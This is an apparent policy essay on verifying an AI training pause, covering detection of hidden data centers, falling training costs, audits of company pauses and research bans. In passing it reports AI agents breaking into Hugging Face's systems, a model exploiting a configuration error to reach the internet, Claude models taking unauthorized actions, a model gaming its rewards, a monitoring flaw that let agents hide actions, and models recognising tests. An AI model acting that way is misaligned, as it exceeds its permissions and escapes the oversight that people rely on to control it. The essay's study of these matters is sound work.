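A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Aircraft and drones can see the cooling equipment from the side and in more detail than satellites can, but a country can close its airspace to them.

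Infrared images can also indicate what happens inside a building. A data center that runs day and night stays at nearly the same temperature, whereas an office or single-shift factory warms up and cools down. Infrared can also detect heat from a building whose owner says it is empty. Some other businesses run around the clock too, so a steady temperature is only a reason to look more closely.

Grid data has a similar weakness. A utility can search its records for customers that draw a lot of power with little change between day and night, and at 10 MW such a customer is easy to find. But it might be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. In a treaty between rivals, the bigger difficulty is that the records belong to utilities in the inspected country,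 whose government may control them. Sites with their own generators may not appear in the records.

Building permits, planning objections and company reports are easy to search, and they often describe a site before it exists. Suppliers of chips and other specialized data center components know more, and Baker and colleagues suggest using both the suppliers' public statements and documents they disclose privately. Journalists can sometimes trace hardware found in a data center back to its supplier. After restricted Nvidia hardware turned up in a Chinese data center, Bloomberg traced one of the racks to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

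Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and look for signs of underground construction. They can also notice when a country's best AI researchers stop publishing and change jobs at the same time. These findings are hard to use in public. A government may lose its source if it reveals the evidence, but otherwise it has to ask others to take its word.

A whistleblower can give a hidden site's address, its purpose and the names of those in charge in a single message. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one report within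 a year is 63%. With 20 people, it is 18% within a year and 80% over the eight years that a small site would need for the reference run. Real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten their families. Rewards, asylum and a safe way to make contact would help counter this.

These methods work best one after another. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, and one of them contains a hidden cluster. Satellite analysis has a 90% chance of flagging that building and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 1,000 buildings. If inspectors visit 18 flagged buildings a year, chosen at random, they have less than a 2% chance of finding the cluster that year. Suppose that checking grid records then rules out 95% of the wrongly flagged buildings and keeps the right one 90% of the time. About 50 wrongly flagged buildings remain, and the inspectors'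 chance rises to 29%. If an employee also tells them which street the cluster is on, they may need only one visit.

### The 10 MW estimate

The sites in Epoch AI's public catalog hold only about 15% of the world's AI chips, but that share is weak evidence of how much a determined search could find. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, using permits, company documents and satellite images. It had no access to utility records or customer lists and could not inspect any sites.

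A program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers gives a better indication of how small a site satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They conclude that satellites are reliable above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below it.

The four sites that the program missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and satellite detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Finding every larger site is strong evidence only if there were many of them. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a method that misses almost one site in ten. The 10 MW figure has some independent support, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only above 5 to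 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data center. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They consider the range very uncertain and say concealment is under-investigated. An ordinary data center becomes easy to see at 10 MW, but a secret one could be up to ten times larger and go unnoticed.

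### What a site just below 10 MW could train

A site just under the limit has almost 10,000 H100-equivalents. The first column of times is based on the speed assumed for the reference run, and the second is based on the faster 8-bit arithmetic that a competent cheater might choose.

| Size of the run | At the reference speed | With faster 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
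| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (reference run) | 7.9 years | 3.2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals with a fixed ceiling on training: two at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft at 10²⁴. A site that satellites might miss would need years to break the highest ceiling but only a few days to break the lowest. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), governments are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. This favors a high ceiling. MIRI's ceiling, which is set low to account for better algorithms, would require a much better way of finding small sites than satellites.

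Newer chips also make the 10 MW limit less reassuring. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW and one with eight B200s at about 14.3 kW. Since a B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, it does about 1.8 times as much computing for the same power. A 10 MW site filled with B200s would have nearly 18,000 H100-equivalents and would finish the reference run in about four and a half years, or in less than two with 8-bit training. A verifier should therefore state its satellites' detection limit in megawatts and recalculate the corresponding computing capacity and training time whenever a more efficient chip comes out.

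A violator could also link several small sites, using training methods in which the sites rarely exchange data. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could finish the reference run in 9.5 months if linking them did not slow training. But if each site has an independent 30% chance of being discovered in that time, the chance that all ten stay hidden is only about 3%.

### How much computing might stay hidden

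The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing could escape a search altogether. The estimate comes from a supplement to Plan A, quoted in the discussion under *additional research for plan a*. The 0.1% used in earlier sections is the optimistic end of this range. The estimate assumes that China begins to divert chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It covers what China could acquire without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so the Americans might still have strong suspicions.

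*Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could account for about 98.5% of AI chips, leaving 1.5% that might be hidden. Most of the chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators can trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Many of the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects, and it has asked for more research on the subject.

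For a pause that starts soon, the range looks optimistic. Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of the world's stock at the time. That share is more than twice the top of the range, although some of the chips are probably in places that American investigators already know about. The same number of chips would be only 0.3% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the world has by early 2029 in the Plan A scenario.

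The project expects that even with 1.5% of the world's computing, a cheat would not gain a decisive advantage for more than a decade. But that estimate is for Plan A, in which the monitored companies keep training better models with nearly all the world's chips, so a cheat has to catch up with models that keep improving. In a pause, the best permitted models would stop improving. If the world had 46 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, 0.1% would be 46,000, enough to finish the reference run in 21 months. A cheat with 1.4%, or 644,000, would need 45 days. One such run would only match GPT-6 Astra, far short of a decisive advantage, but the pause forbids it, and the cheat could go on to the next run.

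A cheat would also need to house 644,000 H100-equivalents, which would fill 64 buildings at 10,000 each. Even if each building had only a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 96%, and its delivery records and staff could lead inspectors to others. Because the estimate assumes that diversion begins a year before the deal, the most useful records are those that chip makers, shippers and customs offices create before the negotiations end. Governments that want the option of a pause could start requiring companies to keep these records now.

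## What outsiders could check when AI companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their training for safety reasons in 2026, before most of the verification equipment described so far existed. Most of the pauses lasted no more than a few weeks. Both companies said publicly that they were not doing certain training, so outsiders faced a small version of the problem of verifying a pause.

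### What OpenAI stopped

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped all frontier model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

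Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, along with other research and work on customer products. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, that it had restarted the large run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It did not say in either post that it had stopped pre-training, the stage that a treaty would most clearly forbid. It also did not give exact dates for the two weeks or the number of chips.

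A second, wider pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted all training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a Verge story. Security tests were apparently an exception. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its new defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that these tests used its strongest models and a lot of computing. A power meter at the data center might therefore have shown heavy use throughout the pause.

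OpenAI ended its September pause after 11 days, restarting reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't announce this until October 23. For those 22 days, someone who had read about the pause on September 27 could have believed it was still in force.

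### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's pause was narrower and harder to observe. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The company temporarily stopped running these tests on unreleased models. It also stopped using "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results) for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring software.

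Removing some environments doesn't necessarily stop a training run, because the model can train on the rest. The chips may stay just as busy, so neither a power meter nor a chip count would detect the change. Anthropic also decided which environments counted as higher-risk and didn't say how many there were.

### The evidence at the time

Almost everything the public knew about these pauses came from the companies. Axios learned of Anthropic's pause from the company's own post, after most of the work had restarted (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). New products didn't show whether training had paused either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 a day after that post, but had probably finished training it some time before.

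In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The official's statement confirmed that OpenAI had told the government what it had told the public. It didn't confirm that any training had stopped, because a company can keep training while it delays a release.

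Two outside researchers were inside OpenAI during at least part of the first pause. METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one person from July 21 to August 11. The pause lasted two weeks and fell somewhere between the mid-July attack and August 18, so it must have overlapped with the visit by at least about a week, and may have fallen entirely within it. But the researchers were there to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. People with this kind of access could have checked the pause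 if asked.

Employees would know whether a training run had stopped, but they may lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that is right, silence from OpenAI's staff is weak evidence that the company kept its pause.

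### Records that could have confirmed the pauses

AI companies probably already keep most of the records that an auditor would need.

| Record | What it could show about a pause | How to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | When each job ran and on how many chips | Replace the names of jobs and staff with codes |
| Cluster allocation records | Which teams got the chips from the stopped runs | Show totals for broad kinds of work |
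| Saved checkpoints | Whether a run restarted from the point where it stopped | Show hashes instead of weights |
| Cloud bills | How many chips the company rented | Hide the prices |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records match what engineers saw | Exclude questions about training methods |

Suppose OpenAI's large run would have used 100,000 H100s. Stopping it for two weeks would free 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company would be unlikely to leave that capacity idle if it had another use for it. The log from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to programs, would list the jobs that used those chip-hours, and the allocation records would show who had approved them. If the reinforcement learning team's chips went to pre-training, OpenAI's statement was true but the company was still training.

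The log covers only what the scheduler ran, and the company could edit it. The auditor would compare the log's total chip-hours with the number of chips on the cloud bills. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the bills come from another company. The bills are better evidence of capacity than of use, because a customer who reserves chips usually pays for them even when they sit idle. The auditor would also inspect a random sample of jobs, since a training run could appear in the log as an evaluation.

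Checkpoints can show that a particular training run did not advance during a pause. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue training. Anthropic used one in February, when it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its rewards. In a pause, a company could give an auditor the hash of its latest checkpoint. It would have to do this on the first day, because a hash supplied later can't show the state of the run when the pause began. When the run restarts, the auditor checks that the file has the same hash. The company could still have trained a copy of the weights in the meantime, so the auditor also needs the scheduler log.

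To check Anthropic's pause, an auditor would also need a list of the environments that supplied tasks to each run. Anthropic probably has much of this information, because since the spring it has required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. Using coded names for the environments, the auditor could compare the list with Anthropic's stated removal dates without seeing the tasks.

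OpenAI's new monitoring system could provide another record in a future pause. In its August 18 post, OpenAI said that automated monitoring was now mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs would normally leave monitoring records, but training without tools might leave none. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw, but the two groups haven't verified the fix.

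An auditor could check all of this evidence without reading a model's weights or training code. The evidence would still reveal how much computing power a company has and how the company divides it, which competitors would like to know, so the auditor would have to keep the figures confidential. Companies have already shared more sensitive material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their unedited reasoning. METR could then say publicly that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor could publish a similar statement about a pause without publishing the logs.

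### What the embedded evaluators may see

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The companies and evaluators then argued over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

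Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is the broadest so far. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer publication rights.

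OpenAI announced four evaluators on November 16, each with a specific task:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training runs.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

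ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that outside assessors at OpenAI can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. But Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to employees OpenAI has approved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits it worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential.

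Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

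Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked evaluators to check that training is not happening. OpenAI's evaluators start from the models, runs and tests the company discloses, so they could examine a declared run closely without learning of an undeclared one. METR is better placed at Anthropic. If its access to internal systems includes the job scheduler, its staff could add up the chip-hours themselves. But their task is to assess risks, incidents and the company's practices, so they may have no reason to do this.

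The White House accord of September 29, in which President Trump and six technology companies agreed on voluntary safety measures, doesn't fill this gap. It encourages each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its safety controls, which needn't include a search for undeclared training runs. To check pauses too, the auditor would need one more sentence in its instructions and access to the scheduler logs and cloud bills.

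### Why a company is easier to check than a state

A government can require a company in its own country to keep scheduler logs, and it can search the company's offices, question staff under oath and prosecute people who destroy records. It can also get matching records from cloud providers and utilities. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The suit is not about the pauses, but a state can usually demand internal documents and testimony in such a case. Investors can also sue a publicly traded company if it makes false statements about its work.

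A state can refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did, and no higher authority can reliably force it to comply. It may also control the utilities, cloud companies and courts that would otherwise provide independent evidence. An employee who reports a company can ask the government for protection, but someone who reports a secret government project may have to leave the country.

A government's powers over domestic companies help only if it wants the pause to hold. The US government might prefer not to look closely at an American company that was pulling ahead of its Chinese competitors. The Chinese government would therefore want to see the logs itself, or have them checked by an auditor chosen by neither the company nor the US government.

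## Cheaper training and continued research during a pause

Every check described so far is designed to detect a prohibited run of a certain size. The reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 320,000 H100s about 90 days, and a site that large is hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If they continue during a pause, a secret model as good as GPT-6 Astra will eventually need only 10,000 H100s, roughly the size below which satellites may miss a data center. Inspectors could then miss the run even if they worked as well as they did when the pause began.

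### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed level of capability. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today will take a third of that in one year and a ninth in two. The gains come from better training methods and better data.

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and co-authors (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computing needed to pre-train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, 3 times a year based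 on the falling price of running models and a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei.

A later study also captures some of the gains from the stages after pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training FLOP, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods and data. k averaged 0.168 across the three generations. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using each generation's k separately gives factors of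 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing result falls. Its author, Aaron Scher, used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest training run that had so far reached each level of an index of ten benchmarks. The computing needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level and about 60 in a weighted average of the levels. In one pair of Chinese models, the newer one beat the older after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the computing, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year.

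Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that this spread makes the method unreliable. Shah also suspected that newer models are better trained for the benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The two disagreed less about how small a run could match a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold reduction and Shah's about 13-fold.

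Newer reviews haven't narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

The catch-up figures matter more for a pause, because a cheat only has to match a model that already exists. The cheat can also train a new model to imitate the existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, imitated a larger language model called BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the computing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar difference between leading and catching up. Over the period it studied, the computing needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency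 by a factor of only 7.5.

Some evidence suggests that a limit on FLOP might hold up better than this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to older models still described newer ones well. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of pre-training kept rising.

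### When the run fits in a hidden site

Going from 320,000 H100s to 10,000 is a reduction of 32 times. If efficiency improves r times a year, it takes

t = log(32) / log(r) years

The second column of the table gives this time. A cheat with 10,000 H100s can start earlier, though, and accept a run longer than 90 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the fastest plan is to wait about two years and then train for 11 months. The third column gives the earliest finish with this approach. The last column shows when a model of the same capability could be trained within the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

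| Efficiency gain per year | Until 10,000 H100s need only 90 days | Earliest finish with 10,000 H100s | Until the run needs only 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 2.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 1.25 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.85 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

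With today's methods, a hidden site of this size would need 7.9 years to finish, so a verifier could ignore it in a three-year pause. But even at the slowest rate in the table, it would finish within three years. Newer chips shorten the time further. Using B200s at the same 10 MW site would cut the 3.2 years to about 2.6.

Declared sites also become more dangerous. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold in a year, an owner with a million H100s could then train an equally capable model in five days instead of 29. Monthly inspections that were adequate at the start would come too late.

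### Whether research would keep its pace

The table assumes that research continues as fast as it does now. A pause would probably slow it, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers can't find out which without large training runs.

Some of the most valuable methods also help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a few inventions that became more useful as companies built larger clusters. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have made training only 20 times as efficient. The evidence is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸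 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise finds that gains in training efficiency range from almost none for some methods to 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that capabilities could stagnate if computing power stopped growing and progress still depended on scale as much as it does now. But it adds that researchers facing a long shortage of computing power might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Anyone secretly training models during a pause would need the same skill.

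A country that mostly copies the leader would also slow down when the leader stops. In a hypothetical example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up once the leader halts.

Other kinds of progress might continue. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent gain to better data and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. During a pause, developers can still prepare data using chips that only run finished models. Those models can also write code and suggest experiments. I would plan for progress to be slower than the catch-up estimates, but not to stop.

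### Lowering the threshold

A treaty can lower its compute limit as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two years. If it improves 16-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to 3.9 × 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil propose an annual meeting to revise the limit, but that might be too infrequent, because at the 16-fold rate the limit would be 16 times too high by the next meeting. The parties could instead agree on an automatic monthly reduction, but they would have to choose a rate. After two years, a limit that assumes 3-fold annual improvement would be about 28 times higher than one that assumes 16-fold.

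Lowering the compute threshold is easier than enforcing the lower one, because smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would also use about as much electricity as millions of mid-size commercial customers each do. Methods for training a model across distant sites make enforcement harder still, and Scher and Thiergart warn that even relatively small data centers may need monitoring.

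If training keeps getting cheaper, lowering the compute limit would eventually stop helping. *The Closing Window* gives the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. It concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on research.

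### Verifying a ban on research

MIRI's draft agreement already contains such restrictions on research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should ban. Scher presented the paper at a workshop, and MIRI describes it as early work.

Small experiments are the biggest difficulty. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, which fit in one server. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters this small. Testing an idea at large scale takes more chips and is easier to detect.

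The number of people involved is more encouraging. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research. If governments made this research a crime, most companies and researchers would stop, and total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure Scher calls speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would stretch the 1.25 years in the table to 12.5. That is probably too hopeful, because the researchers who carried on might be the best ones, working in a well-funded state project, and a tenth of the researchers usually make more than a tenth of the progress.

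The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, including researcher education and the whole last group, prevent violations or support other checks but don't detect anything themselves.

| Target | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
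| Declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements by staff; advance registration of research; review before publication; researcher education; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; detection of banned experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
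| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; protecting methods and data |

### The strongest mechanisms

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for informants' families.

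A government may still punish informants or intercept their messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that every employee visit the verifier for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. That would be impractical at TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. A small research group may have too few people for the verifier to rely on informants. At the 1% yearly chance per person assumed earlier, a group of five has a 5% chance of producing a report each year.

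For companies that declare themselves, Scher favors automated checks. An AI system would read all their code and experiment logs but give inspectors only limited findings, such as that a program contains a new training method, so that the companies' secrets stay private. Inspectors would need proof that a company had submitted all its code, and someone would have to make sure that the reviewing AI could not be tricked.

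Reviewing the code submitted for large training runs is also promising, because it could reveal new methods. A cheat might invent a method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large declared cluster. If the code contains an unfamiliar method that matters for frontier AI, inspectors have evidence of banned research. But this only helps if the treaty permits some training, and it can't catch a cheat who also runs the final training in secret.

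### The most intrusive mechanisms

Several mechanisms would intrude heavily on people's work and private lives. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones, on computers that report their activity to foreign inspectors. Investigators could search their homes, files and computers. Undercover agents could offer them jobs on fake secret projects. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require their staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists haven't established that these tests are reliable. Scher would use weak results only as a reason to investigate further.

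Monitoring inference would affect far more people, because software would have to check every question to a model and every answer for signs of AI research. If a service handled 17 billion requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 1.7 million innocent requests each day. Nobody could read them all, so the service would need a second automated filter, and a clever user might get past both.

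### Objections and replies

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression and excessive surveillance. Under the paper's safeguards, an international judge appointed with the host country's consent would approve searches, and officials from a researcher's own country would oversee interviews. Automated reviews would involve a person only when something looked wrong. These protections seem adequate for companies, which have lawyers and already accept audits. They would do less to protect a scientist in a country without independent courts, where the government could call any unwelcome work restricted research.

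A ban could also stop useful work, including research that makes AI safer. *The Closing Window* argues for restrictions aimed narrowly at research that increases general capabilities. MIRI's draft distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make research transparent instead of banning it. Rivals could then check what researchers are doing, but a hidden site could also use any efficient training method the researchers publish.

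Safety research may help a pause last. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries have enough reason to cooperate until month 18.9. If each also does extra safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because the agreement becomes more valuable to them and cheating becomes less valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The exact months depend on assumed values, but the example suggests that a ban broad enough to stop safety work could shorten the pause.

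Defining what the ban covers may be the hardest part of writing it. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and its inventor may not know this beforehand. Better training data is even harder to define as a violation. Scher proposes that researchers register their plans and get a ruling before they start. If a banned project still went ahead, either the reviewers made a mistake or the researchers deliberately evaded the rules, so researchers would have fewer excuses. Reviewers would still have to predict where research leads, which Scher admits is difficult.

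Tests of finished models could catch some violations that other checks miss. If computing and research are both frozen, a new model that performs better than expected is a reason to investigate. Tests can't prove a violation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models now recognize when they are being tested. Tests also can't detect a model that its owner keeps secret.

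All these restrictions would weaken if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, without recruiting experts who might reveal it. Scher already considers hidden data centers the most difficult problem. Governments therefore have a reason to begin a pause before such models exist, and to protect the weights of the models that come closest.

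## How the scarce input changes verification: chips, power or capital

Better methods reduce how much computing a secret training run needs, but the run still takes chips, electricity and money. These inputs are rarely equally scarce, and what inspectors can learn during a pause depends partly on which one was short when it began. If companies are using every chip they can get, someone will probably notice when 100,000 are missing. But 100,000 chips sitting in a warehouse look normal if companies already have more than they can power.

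### What makes an input binding

The binding input is the one whose shortage currently limits how large training runs can be. More of it would allow a larger run, while more of the others would not. For a single company, the number of chips it can run is roughly the smallest of three numbers:

- chips delivered
- available power / power per chip
- budget / cost per working chip

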